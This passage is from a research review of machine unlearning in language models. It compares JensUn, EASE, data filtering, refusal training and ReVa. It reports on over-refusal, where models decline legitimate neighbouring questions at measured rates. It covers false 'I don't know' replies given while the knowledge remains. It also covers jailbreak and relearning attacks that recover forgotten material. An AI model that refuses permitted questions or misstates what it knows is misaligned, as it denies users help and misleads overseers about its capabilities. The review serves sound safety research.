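| SimNPO | 32% | 50.4% | 0.10 |
| RMU | 12% | 59.1% | 0.37 |
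| NPO | 6% | 44.8% | 0.27 |
| Gradient difference | 2% | 46.8% | 0.22 |
| JensUn's targets with Kullback–Leibler loss | 1% | 51.3% | 0.36 |
| JensUn | 0% | 56.0% | 0.48 |

The last two rows are the most informative comparison because they use the same targets and differ only in the loss. Forgetting is almost identical, so the Jensen–Shannon loss mainly improved the model's performance outside the forgotten material.

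Retraining can revive forgotten answers even when the new material doesn't contain them. The JensUn model answered 3% of the forgotten questions after further training on unrelated facts, but 23% after training on the retain set, about the same as RMU's 24%. When Singh and colleagues doubled the amount of unlearning, JensUn's 23% fell to 3%, while RMU's score hardly changed. The durability in the paper's title therefore depends on long unlearning, and few of the other methods left the model usable after that. In a harder test, the researchers retaught two of the five topics to the JensUn model that had undergone the longer unlearning, and it answered at most 9 of 60 questions on the other three.

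Forgetting whole people was more costly. On RWKU, with ten people to forget, JensUn cut accuracy on rephrased questions from 78.6% to 6.1%, but accuracy on neighbouring questions fell from 60.8% to 42.4%. With twenty people and the same settings, it still answered 16.9% of the forgotten questions. (Outright refusals of neighbouring questions were uncommon in the history test.)

### Correcting answers as the model writes them

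*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* questions the targets that unlearning methods train models to match. Training a model to refuse is correct only if a model retrained without the material would refuse too. Suppressing particular answers lets paraphrases through if the developer suppresses too few, and removes answers that the retained data support if the developer suppresses too many. If a retrained model would give some group of answers to a question 30% of the time, and unlearning limits them to 5%, the two models must differ by at least 25 percentage points on that question, however well the training goes.

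The paper's alternative, called EASE, estimates how much the forget set contributes to each prediction and subtracts it. It uses two small assistant models made from the original. The deletion assistant learns the forget set and the retained examples most similar to it. The compensation assistant learns only those similar retained examples. Training also makes both assistants spread their predictions evenly on less related material, so that they have little effect there. As the full model chooses each token, EASE combines the scores from all three:

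$$\ell_{\text{EASE}}=\ell_D-\beta^-\ell^-+\beta^+\ell^+$$

$\ell_D$ is the full model's score for a token, $\ell^-$ and $\ell^+$ are the scores from the deletion and compensation assistants, and the two $\beta$ values set the weight of each assistant's score. Subtracting the deletion score lowers support for forgotten answers, and adding the compensation score restores support for neighbouring answers that the subtraction also lowered.

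In one example, the question described a TOFU author the models were meant to forget, using her father's profession and the language of her books. Models trained with NPO, SimNPO, RMU and gradient difference all gave her name. The model trained with EASE gave a different, plausible name, as did a model that had never been trained on information about her.

The jailbreak test used the 40 questions from TOFU's 1% split. Both attacks began by giving the model true facts about the author, either in the same prompt or in an earlier turn. The table shows how much wording the replies shared with the true answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. ULD is an earlier method that also subtracts an assistant's predictions.

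| Model | Facts in the same prompt | Facts in an earlier turn |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.509 | 0.529 |
| Never trained on the forget set | 0.411 | 0.429 |
| SimNPO | 0.486 | 0.544 |
| Gradient difference | 0.439 | 0.428 |
| NPO | 0.312 | 0.266 |
| ULD | 0.268 | 0.267 |
| EASE | 0.238 | 0.251 |

EASE has the lowest score of the seven, two of which are reference models, so it beat four other unlearning methods. The never-trained model can't leak the answers, yet it scores above 0.4, presumably because a sensible guess shares many words with the truth. Scores below that level therefore can't mean that less has leaked. By the paper's standard of matching a retrained model, gradient difference did best here and EASE scored too low, perhaps because it avoids wording that would appear in a guess made without knowing the answer. On ordinary questions EASE did much better by that standard,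 and its truth ratios were closer to the retrained model's than those of SimNPO or ULD.

EASE does not remove anything from the original weights, and the paper does not claim that it does. Anyone with those weights could run the model without the correction, so EASE is an option for a company that keeps the model on its own servers and can accept about 1.56 times the computation.

### Never teaching the material

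Filtering removes unwanted material from the training data, so the model never learns it. Its supporters largely agree with the sceptics about unlearning. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has acquired it.

The largest of these experiments came a few months earlier, in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents related to hazardous biology. Their stronger filter used a list of technical terms and removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

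They also made the WMDP biology questions harder to answer with shortcuts, because always picking the longest option scores 46%. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance, and an automated search for jailbreaks raised their scores only slightly. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on related biology, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training.

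Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, which let them keep the harmless parts of a page. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and slightly worse than normal on biology. It also confidently made false claims, such as that bone cysts are a type of bacteria, but it learned to refuse medical questions more readily than an unfiltered model.

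Filtering's advantage over unlearning varies a lot with the kind of filtering. Relearning medicine took 13 times as much text after token removal as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. The 1.5-fold advantage is far below the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, though the two studies compared filtering against different safeguards and measured recovery differently.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, alternated gradient ascent with normal training on filtered data while the model was still learning. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their 1-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much medical text as a model trained with filtering alone. Perhaps the timing of gradient ascent matters as much as its lack of a lower bound.

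However much filtering improves, developers must still choose what to exclude before training, so it can't help a person who finds their details in a finished model and asks the company to delete them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, and that it is expensive, makes errors and can lower the quality of the data.

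A filtered model can also use material in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' models did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's activations on harmful text, largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood supplied passages combined with further training. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the passage may not need the model's help. They also suggest that a company could make use of the weakness by giving trusted users access to a database of the excluded material.

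### Who tests the defences

Most of the evidence for robust forgetting comes from the people who designed the defences, often using attacks fixed in advance. JensUn's 0% was measured on a fixed list of rephrasings, and EASE was tested with two kinds of prompt on 40 questions. As with RMU, an attack adapted to either method might recover more knowledge.

Yuan and colleagues refitted their automated search to the models they had defended. The search still recovered some forgotten material, but the gain was nearly twice as large on undefended models. Singh and colleagues added hints and fill-in-the-blank versions of their questions, and JensUn still scored 0%. They acknowledge that stronger attacks or longer conversations might do better.

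The case for filtering depends less on failed attacks, because there is reason to expect a model to lack the knowledge if the documents were never in its training data. But filters miss some documents, and O'Brien and colleagues describe their tests as only a lower bound on what a better attack could recover.

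## The view that a model should say "I don't know" about what it was made to forget

When EASE made a model give a plausible wrong name for a forgotten author, its designers counted that as a success, because a model that had never learned about the author also made up a name. Other researchers think a model asked about forgotten material should instead say that it doesn't know, even if a model retrained without the material would have invented an answer.

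### The harm in an invented answer

Models often invent answers. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, examined a model that had never been trained on TOFU's forget set. GPT-4o judged 74% of its answers about the missing authors to be hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements. Asked about the parents of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, an invented author whose father is a civil engineer and whose mother is unemployed, the model described a renowned makeup artist and a dedicated research scientist. This model is perfect by TOFU's standard, because forget quality measures how closely an unlearned model resembles one that was never trained on the forget set.

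Yuan, Pang and colleagues see two problems when a model gives false answers about a person who has asked a company to delete their details. First, the person can't tell whether a wrong answer comes from the unlearning or is an ordinary mistake. Second, other people may believe the false answer and repeat it, and the person might then have to reveal the truth to correct it.

In *LUNAR*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) asked unlearned models for the date of a contract between two invented companies. The models unlearned with gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO all gave false dates. The model trained with LUNAR, their own method, named both companies and said it could not determine the date. They use the term "controllability" for a model's ability to state explicitly that it cannot respond, in coherent text that fits the question. The preference version of refusal training fell short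 because its reply, "I'm not sure what you're asking", wrongly suggested that the question was unclear.

Shen and colleagues describe their goal as imitating a retrained model that says it can't answer. But the retrained model in their example also made up a date. The case for refusal therefore has to rest on what is good for users, because imitating a retrained model would often mean answering instead of refusing.

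Broken text is less likely to mislead anyone, but it gives the user no information and can be a sign of wider damage. Gu and colleagues tested an NPO model that answered 1,591 general knowledge questions correctly before unlearning but only 53 afterward, and that no longer followed instructions at all.

### Two formulas for refusal training

The plain version of refusal training, which Maini and colleagues included in TOFU, minimises this sum:

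$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f,\;y_{\text{idk}}\in D_{\text{idk}}}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{idk}}\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

In the first term, $x$ is a forget-set question and $y_{\text{idk}}$ is a reply chosen at random from $D_{\text{idk}}$, a list of 100 ways to say "I don't know". $\pi_\theta(y_{\text{idk}}\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives that reply. The negative logarithm falls as this probability rises, so training makes the reply more likely. If the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.9, the loss on that question falls from 4.6 to 0.1. The second term is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, where $y$ is the correct answer.

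This formula does not include the true answers to the forget-set questions, which helps explain why those answers stayed so probable in the REBEL experiments. Yuan, Pang and colleagues also found that the true answers stayed probable. They measured the probability of each word of the true answer given the words before it, so a model that has learned to begin its reply differently may still give the rest of the old answer as high a probability as before.

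The preference version uses direct preference optimization (DPO), the paired method from which NPO was derived. Zhang and colleagues give its general formula. For unlearning, the refusal is the better reply and the true answer is the worse one:

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{idk}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{idk}}\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

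Here $y$ is the true answer to the forget-set question and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before unlearning. The first fraction measures how much more likely the refusal has become since then, and the second measures the same for the true answer. The function $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how sharply the loss responds to it.

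Suppose $\beta=1$. At the start of training both fractions equal 1, so $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the refusal becomes ten times as likely and the true answer a tenth as likely, $\sigma$ rises to 0.99 and the loss drops to 0.01. The loss would be the same if the refusal became a hundred times as likely and the true answer did not change, so the loss can fall without the true answer becoming less likely. In the REBEL experiments, the true answer became very unlikely anyway.

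Developers usually add a retain loss to the preference version too. Maini and colleagues tried DPO for TOFU but found it unstable and settled on the plain version, though they still called it preference optimization. Yuan, Pang and colleagues later added a penalty, called answer preservation, for refusing questions from the retain set.

### What counts as honest

Gu and colleagues give the most developed account of what a refusal should achieve. They borrow two ideas from research on honesty in language models. Self-knowledge means recognising what the model knows and what it doesn't, and self-expression means conveying this consistently. An honestly unlearned model has to meet two conditions:

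- On retained material, it stays as useful and as honest as it was before.
- On forgotten material, it has really lost the knowledge, says so, and keeps saying so when someone asks again.

They count a reply about forgotten material as dishonest if the model confidently reconstructs the material, makes up a substitute, or says it doesn't know but then abandons that answer after a reworded question or a mild follow-up. They don't count variation in creative writing as dishonest.

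The first of these is an odd use of the word, because a model that states a fact it was meant to forget has failed at unlearning but has reported its knowledge accurately. The paper's title, *Unlearners Can Lie*, also overstates its evidence, which shows false and inconsistent replies but no intention to deceive. The definition is still useful because it rules out both the fluent made-up answers that TOFU rewards and refusals that conceal intact knowledge.

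They tested nine methods in three families:

- The refusal family had one method, plain refusal training with answer preservation.
- Three methods scramble the model's internal state on forget-set text. They are RMU, a variant called BLUR that protects retained knowledge more carefully, and ME+GD, which trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about every next word.
- Five methods push down the probability of the old answers. They are gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO, and versions of the first two with sharpness-aware minimization, a technique that makes the result less sensitive to small changes in the weights.

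None of the nine met the standard. Most experiments used Zephyr-7B and the biology part of WMDP, with about 1,200 of its questions asked in open-ended form. Models from the second and third families rarely declined to answer, even when the prompt reminded them to refuse if they were unsure.

### Whether the refusal survives a follow-up

A model might take back a refusal as soon as the user questions it, so counting refusals is not enough. After each refusal, Gu and colleagues asked the model, in the same conversation, whether it was really sure that it didn't know. The refusal stood if the model said yes or declined again. Their main score multiplies the share of questions declined at first by the share of those refusals that stood.

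| Model | Declined at first | Declined over two rounds | Refusals that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.9% | 1.5% | 83% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% | 14% |
| ME+GD | 3.6% | 3.1% | 87% |
| BLUR | 8.8% | 6.6% | 76% |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.4% | 26.2% | 41% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% | 75% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% | 98% |

Gu and colleagues' method, ReVa, produced about as many refusals on a first question as refusal training did. On the follow-up, the refusal-trained model abandoned well over half of its refusals, compared with a quarter for the ReVa model.

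The follow-up is much milder than a jailbreak. Gu and colleagues intend it to represent ordinary users, and say that passing it is necessary for honesty but not sufficient. The follow-up also doesn't include a request for the answer, so a model that fails has withdrawn its claim of ignorance but may not have revealed anything. Even "I'm not sure" counts as a failure, although that reply could be honest.

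The comparison may also be unfair to refusal training. In the example replies that Gu and colleagues give from its training data, the model cannot provide information about biological weapons or isn't able to discuss them, but no reply mentions a lack of knowledge. A model that has declined on those grounds can answer "no" without contradicting itself when asked whether it is sure it doesn't know. Some of the drop from 63.4% to 26.2% could therefore come from a mismatch between the training replies and the follow-up question. The experiment would be more convincing if the model had been trained to reply "I don't know".

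### How ReVa works

ReVa (refusal-vector alignment) adapts the idea behind RMU. RMU pushes the model's activations on forget-set text towards a random direction, which gives the model no particular way to respond. ReVa instead pushes them towards the state the model is in when it is about to say it doesn't know.

To find that state, Gu and colleagues gave an RMU model 20 questions that nobody could answer, such as how many neurons a particular private individual has, with instructions to admit uncertainty. They recorded the activations just before the model began each reply and averaged them to get a refusal direction, $\mathbf r$. They then trained the model to minimise

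$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\big\lVert M_\theta(t;x)-c\,\mathbf r\big\rVert^2\right]$$

where $x$ is now a forget-set text, $|x|$ is its length in tokens, $M_\theta(t;x)$ is the activation at one chosen layer for token $t$, and $c$ sets the size of the target. The loss is the average squared distance between the activations and the refusal state. As with RMU, a second term protects the model's behaviour on ordinary text.

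ReVa's training took about six minutes, while ordinary refusal training took three and a half hours. ReVa also did less damage to the model's other abilities. The model scored almost the same as the original on general knowledge. It followed 94.6% of instructions, compared with 86.8% when refusal training came after RMU and 26.6% after refusal training alone.

The ReVa model also seemed more honest than the original on retained material. It scored 71.4 at ignoring worked examples designed to mislead it, compared with 53.4 for the original, and it endorsed 91% of its own earlier answers, up from 88%. The second measure is weak evidence of honesty, since a model that endorsed every answer it had given would score 100%.

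ReVa depends on the unlearning that comes before it. When Gu and colleagues skipped RMU, the model declined only 2.4% of the forget-set questions and its multiple-choice accuracy stayed at 64.7%, the same as before unlearning. The model also refuses less often when questions are repeated. In a longer test with natural rephrasings and no jailbreak attempts, it declined 64.0% of questions in the first round, 41.2% in the third and 25.5% in the fifth.

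### A false "I don't know" in multiple choice

Multiple-choice questions seem to make it easier to measure how often a model admits ignorance. Gu and colleagues added a fifth option, "I don't know", to the forget-set questions. Models trained with NPO and SimNPO often chose it, which looked like honesty. The NPO version of Llama 3 chose it 71.0% of the time, compared with 12.1% for the original model.

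As a control, they kept the fifth option but replaced its text with an irrelevant remark about liking the weather in California. The NPO model's rate of choosing it stayed at 71.1% and the SimNPO model's at about 57%, while the original model's fell to 2.4%. The unlearned models were evidently choosing the option by its position and ignoring its text. Gu and colleagues trace this to the training, which lowers the probabilities of the correct answers so much that the models avoid the first four letters and assign extremely high probability to whatever is left.

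They then placed the extra option at random among the five positions, where blind guessing would select it 20% of the time.

| Model | Chose "I don't know" | Chose the irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 9.9% | 3.7% |
| Refusal training | 22.4% | 19.6% |
| RMU | 18.3% | 15.5% |
| Gradient difference | 19.7% | 17.9% |
| NPO | 19.2% | 17.7% |
| SimNPO | 20.8% | 19.9% |

The two rates differ by no more than three percentage points in every unlearned model. Even refusal training, which teaches a model to decline in conversation, produced hardly any preference for the meaningful option. ReVa doesn't solve this problem either, since its models chose "I don't know" less than 10% of the time when it was the last option. The ability to admit ignorance in open conversation apparently doesn't carry over to choosing from a list of answers.

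### Refusals in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a series of steps before they answer, so the forgotten facts can appear in the steps as well as in the answer. Yoon, Jeung and No (2025), in *R-TOFU*, extended TOFU to cover this. They had GPT-4o write a plausible chain of reasoning for every TOFU question and trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, a smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1, on the result. They then compared three ways to teach it to refuse:

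- The answer-only refusal replaces the answer with "I don't know" and leaves the reasoning alone.
- The flat refusal replaces both the reasoning and the answer with "I don't know".
- The reasoned refusal replaces the reasoning with a natural attempt at the question that becomes hesitant and ends in uncertainty.

The table shows the results when the model had to forget 1% of the data. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The overall score is the average of the other three.

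| Refusal style | Model utility | Forgetting in answers | Forgetting in reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Flat | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Reasoned | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Yoon and colleagues think the reasoned refusal works best because it blocks the steps that would lead back to the answer while the model keeps its habit of reasoning. But the reasoned refusal had the lowest utility of the three, and its advantage shrank as the forget set grew. With 10% of the data to forget, it scored 0.40 overall, the flat refusal scored 0.39, and gradient ascent on the reasoning alone scored 0.45, so refusing was no longer the best approach.

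The overall score also doesn't measure honesty. GPT-4o wrote the hesitant reasoning to simulate confusion, and the model learned to reproduce it. If the model still has the knowledge, a page of apparent struggle is more misleading than a flat refusal. Yoon and colleagues found reason to suspect that the model kept some of it, because forgotten answers could reappear when they prevented the model from reasoning or cut its reasoning short. For example, training the model to give a flat refusal seemed to produce complete forgetting by the fourth round, but only when the model could reason normally.

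### When "I don't know" is untrue

When a model says "I don't know", it makes a claim about itself, and after refusal training that claim is often false. The clearest example is answer-only refusal in R-TOFU, where the model's reasoning still contained nearly all the forgotten material before it said that it didn't know. The claim is also false when training masks knowledge without removing it. In Gu and colleagues' tests on Llama 3, refusal training lowered multiple-choice accuracy on the hazardous questions only from 71.1% to 70.7%, so an "I don't know" from that model would have misled a user about what it knew.

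Supporters of refusal mostly accept this objection. Gu and colleagues call refusals from ordinary refusal training "shallow and deceptive", so they remove the knowledge first and then teach the model to refuse. The removal step is the weak point, since Łucki and colleagues had already recovered most of what RMU seemed to remove. ReVa therefore makes "I don't know" a fair description of what the model can do in normal use, but not of what its weights contain.

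Chen and colleagues try to do both steps at once in models that handle images and text. Their goal, which they call honest ignorance, has three conditions. The model must decline questions about forgotten people while still answering others, maintain its general performance, and show no usable preference for or against the right answer when it has to choose an answer. The last condition includes preferences against the right answer because a model that always ranked it last would still reveal it.

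Their method lowers the probability of the words containing the forgotten fact and teaches the model to refuse. A frozen copy of the model, instructed to treat the information as unavailable, supplies the example refusals. The training blocks the forgotten words from that copy's predictions so that the model can't relearn them from it.

They then tested the two parts separately on Qwen3-VL, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Before unlearning, the model correctly answered 61.7% of multiple-choice questions about the people.

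| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy with refusals barred | Quality of refusals (highest score 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 5.0% | 15.8% | 4.4 |
| Refusal part only | 42.5% | 50.0% | 4.1 |
| Suppression part only | 53.3% | 58.3% | 1.1 |

The model trained only to refuse still chose the right answer half the time when it couldn't decline, so many of its claims of ignorance were untrue. Suppression alone hardly lowered accuracy and didn't teach the model to admit ignorance. When training combined the two, accuracy fell below the 25% expected from guessing, which could mean that the model still recognised the right answers and avoided them. Chen and colleagues tested this by using simple rules to pick answers from the model's rankings. The best rule was right 30% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance, so by that test the model's "I don't know" was close to true.

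The other way to meet the objection is to have the model say "I won't answer". This is true whether or not the knowledge remains, and it suits hazardous subjects, where a developer has no reason to hide that a topic is off limits. Published refusal rates are of little use in judging which statement is better, because researchers often treat the two as the same. The software that Gu and colleagues used to detect refusals counts both "I don't know" and "unable to answer" as refusals. Shen and colleagues do distinguish them when choosing which layer of the model to train, favouring replies that express inability and penalising those that cite harm or ethics. Yet one version of LUNAR produces statements of inability by steering the model towards its reaction to harmful requests.

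Openly refusing to answer a question about private information confirms that there is something to withhold. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, give the example of a medical assistant that has unlearned the link between a patient and HIV treatment. If it answers other questions about the patient normally but refuses one about HIV treatment, the refusal discloses the link. They showed that an outsider can use such patterns to work out which questions a model was trained to forget. "I don't know" is safer only if the model also says it about things it never learned. A model that usually guesses but says "I don't know" about one patient's treatment reveals as much as a model that refuses.

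## The view that refusing costs too much on legitimate questions

A model trained to respond "I don't know" to questions about forgotten material may give the same response to unrelated questions. Some researchers, including several who design refusal methods, consider these false refusals the main drawback of refusal training. Chen and colleagues, who favor "I don't know" responses, warn that they can spread to questions the model should still answer.

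The concern dates from the first TOFU experiments, in 2024. All four baseline methods, including refusal training, greatly reduced the model's utility when it had to forget more than 1% of the data. On Llama 2, refusal training cut utility sharply at first while forget quality rose. With more training, utility partly recovered and forget quality fell again. Those experiments used the simplest form of refusal training on models from 2023, so they are limited evidence of how large the problem is now.

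A year later, *SEPS* (Jeung, Yoon and No, 2025) compared several versions of refusal training on TOFU, again with Llama 2. The table shows utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, on questions the model should still answer.

| Version of refusal training | Forgetting 1% | Forgetting 5% | Forgetting 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Preference version | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| With answer preservation | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

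The score is a harmonic mean of four measures, so a value of 0.02 means at least one of them was 0.02 or lower. A model that replied "I don't know" to nearly every question could easily score that low. The last row supports this explanation, because answer preservation, which penalises refusals of retained questions, prevented most of the collapse. Surprisingly, forgetting 10% did less harm than forgetting 5%. Perhaps the larger forget set meant longer training, which gave the model time to recover, as in the original experiments.

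### Why refusals spread

Questions about forgotten and retained information often look alike. Au and colleagues reduced TOFU's 4,000 questions to 74 basic ones, such as where an author was born. A model that has to forget two authors should decline that question for those two and answer it for the other 198, though the questions differ only in the author's name.

Au and colleagues found that a model made to forget one relationship between two parties also refused questions about other relationships involving one of them. Repetitive phrasing in the forget set seems to add to the problem. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that rewording the forget set in varied ways before unlearning eased the trade-off between forgetting and utility.

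Refusing is also easier to learn than answering. Every forget-set question gets the same kind of short reply, while each retained question needs its own answer. A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the probability that the model refuses a question $x$ is

$$p(x)=\sigma\big(b+s(x)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, $b$ is a general tendency to refuse, and $s(x)$ depends on the particular question. If training rewards refusals on the forget set $D_f$ and answers on the retain set $D_r$, it changes $b$ in proportion to

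$$\sum_{x\in D_f}\big(1-p(x)\big)-\sum_{x\in D_r}p(x)$$

Before training, the model almost never refuses, so $p(x)$ is close to 0 for every question. Each forget-set question adds almost 1 to the total, and each retained question subtracts almost nothing. With 200 forget-set questions, the push on the general tendency is about 200 times the push on the part specific to any one question, so the model starts to refuse in general before it learns which questions to refuse.

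Training on retained questions counteracts refusal only once the model has begun to refuse those questions. How often the model ends up refusing then depends on the mix of examples. TOFU uses at most one retained question for each forgotten one. If a model trained on an even mix could not distinguish the two groups at all, it would settle at refusing half of all questions. Very few questions in ordinary use concern forgotten material, so a model trained on an even mix is much too cautious. Chen and colleagues train mostly on retained examples for this reason.

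Jeung and colleagues found signs of a general habit of refusing in models that had kept most of their utility. They put two questions in one prompt and found that refusals depended more on a question's position than on its subject. After refusal training on the 1% split, the models often refused the second question even when both were about retained authors, and they did worse on it than on a forgotten question asked alone. When a forgotten question came first and a retained one second, the models tended to answer the forgotten question and refuse the retained one.

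Retained examples are meant to stop the model from refusing legitimate questions, but they cover few of the questions that people might ask. In the original TOFU runs, training went through the forget set five times. On the 1% split, with its 40 forgotten questions, the model therefore saw at most 200 of the 3,960 retained questions. Developers working with real models also lack the complete list of what to keep that TOFU provides. *CURaTE* (2026) lists retain sets of 150 to 3,800 examples for four benchmarks and notes that collecting good ones can take a long time. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) found that using a diverse range of examples gave a better balance between forgetting and utility than relying on a single set of neighbouring ones.

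Standard tests can miss the resulting damage. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave unlearned models harmless questions from MMLU, a general knowledge exam. A model unlearned with RMU answered 56.4% correctly, but only 29.4% when a WMDP question came before each harmless one, close to the 25% expected from guessing. In one example, the model named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but wrote gibberish when the same question followed a preface about biosecurity.

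Some of the drop probably comes from the distracting text, since the score of a model trained with Ling and colleagues' own method also fell, from 56.6% to 43.0%. These failures were wrong or broken answers, not refusals, but they still show that a good MMLU score is weak evidence that a model can answer innocent questions close to the forgotten subject.

### Why resisting jailbreaks makes it worse

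A jailbreak disguises a question about unlearned knowledge so that it looks less like the examples in the forget set. To catch it, the model has to refuse questions that resemble those examples less closely, including many legitimate ones. For example, a biology student's homework question may look the same as a request disguised as homework.

Zhong, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation*, measured both sides of this trade-off on the Harry Potter novels. They trained a model to refuse questions about the books, with or without a jailbreak, and to answer neighbouring and general questions. They also tested the original model with instructions in the prompt, giving it either the instructions for every goal at once or only the instruction that applied to the question. The second method requires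 someone to sort the questions in advance.

| Model | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Neighbouring questions | General questions (score out of 100) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 70.5% | 57.3% | 84.3 | 60.8% |
| Refusal training | 1.5% | 50.7% | 49.6 | 50.2% |
| All instructions at once | 13.5% | 26.8% | 60.9 | 60.3% |
| Only the relevant instruction | 6.7% | 58.5% | 80.1 | 60.7% |

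Refusal training stopped nearly every jailbreak but made the model much worse at other tasks. Zhong and colleagues blame excessive refusing, but that is probably only part of the explanation. The training also seems to have damaged the model's knowledge, because accuracy fell by more than ten points even on MMLU, where the answer options don't include a refusal.

The last two rows are cleaner evidence because instructions don't change the model's weights. With all the instructions at once, the model kept its general knowledge but got fewer than half as many neighbouring questions right. These questions were multiple-choice, with options such as "I do not know". With only the relevant instruction, the model resisted most jailbreaks and did as well on neighbouring questions as it had before, but someone else had to decide which questions it should refuse and which it should answer.

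Singh and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they used JensUn, their refusal-based method, to make a model forget ten famous people. Raising the learning rate 2.5-fold cut correct fill-in-the-blank answers about those people from 16.3% to 7.8%, but it also cut correct answers to neighbouring questions from 40.8% to 29.2%. Plain refusal training kept the score on neighbouring questions at 60.4%, about the same as before unlearning, because it barely changed the model. The model still answered 89.1% of the questions about the ten people, down from 91.0%.

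Weakening the forgetting doesn't always restore much legitimate knowledge. When Singh and colleagues gave the retain loss ten times as much weight on the questions about historical events, the JensUn model went from answering none of the forgotten questions to answering 48%, but its accuracy on neighbouring questions rose only from 49.2% to 50.3%.

### Counting false refusals in JensUn

Accuracy scores don't distinguish refusals from wrong answers, so Singh and colleagues also counted refusals. They asked 400 questions close to the forgotten historical topics, each in its original wording and nine others, which gave 4,000 replies. Refusals made up 3.4% of the replies and broken, repetitive fragments of a refusal another 0.8%, for a total of 4.2%, or about 168 replies. None of these was exactly "No idea", the reply that JensUn trains the model to give, so a search for that phrase would have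 found no false refusals.

The rate depended heavily on the topic:

| Neighbouring questions about | Refusals and broken refusals |
|---|---|
| Space missions | 0.5% |
| Eruptions and earthquakes | 0.9% |
| Subjects close to the Salem witch trials | 2.8% |
| Subjects close to the Cod Wars | 9.0% |

The Cod Wars were disputes between Britain and Iceland over fishing rights. Someone asking about related subjects would get a refusal 18 times as often as someone asking about space missions, a difference the 4.2% average does not show.

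All the refusals came from about 47 questions. For the other 88.2% of questions, the model refused none of the ten wordings. On average, it refused three or four wordings of each question in the smaller group, so a user could often avoid a refusal by rephrasing, much as people rephrase to get past refusals that developers intend.

The 4.2% may be too low an estimate for neighbouring questions in general, because JensUn's training included these 400 questions as material to keep, and the model may refuse more often on questions it wasn't trained on. However, the original model answered only 52.6% of the 400 questions correctly, so some of the refusals probably replaced wrong answers. Those aren't false refusals, and they may even be improvements.

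### Refusals in image-and-text models

Models that handle both images and text can mistake a harmless request for one about forgotten material in more ways, because either the picture or the wording may resemble something in the forget set. Jin, Han and Kim (2026) studied this problem in *Which Concepts to Forget and How to Refuse?*, using models that received 16 deletion requests one after another. Twelve requests concerned unsafe subjects such as weapons and violence, and four concerned ordinary categories of images. After each request, they checked how often the model still answered questions about material that nobody had asked it to forget.

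With five older methods, the models answered only 8.8% to 43.1% of these questions after the last request. They averaged 36% to 55% over the whole sequence, so refusals became more common as requests accumulated. Some models refused because an innocent question used the same instruction as a forgotten one. Others described a harmless picture as violent, apparently because it vaguely resembled pictures in the forget set.

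Jin and colleagues' own method, CORE, answered 88.0%. It includes a step that weakens the push towards refusing when the input has little in common with the forgotten material. In a test of the method's parts, CORE answered 92.9% of the retained questions with this step and 7.7% without it. Jin and colleagues explain that the parts of the model that produce refusals train only on material to refuse, so they get no retained examples to show them when to stay inactive. This is the most extreme form of the coverage problem.

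The comparison with older methods overstates how badly current unlearning performs. Four of the five older methods were designed to teach models new tasks in sequence, not to make them forget. A model trained with a newer unlearning method answered 81.8% of the questions in the same test. Some questions also go unanswered for reasons unrelated to unlearning. When Jin and colleagues used a different language model, it answered only 82.8% of the retained questions before any unlearning.

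### How small rates add up

Even a false-refusal rate as low as 4.2% can produce more false refusals than intended ones, because questions about forgotten material are rare in ordinary use.

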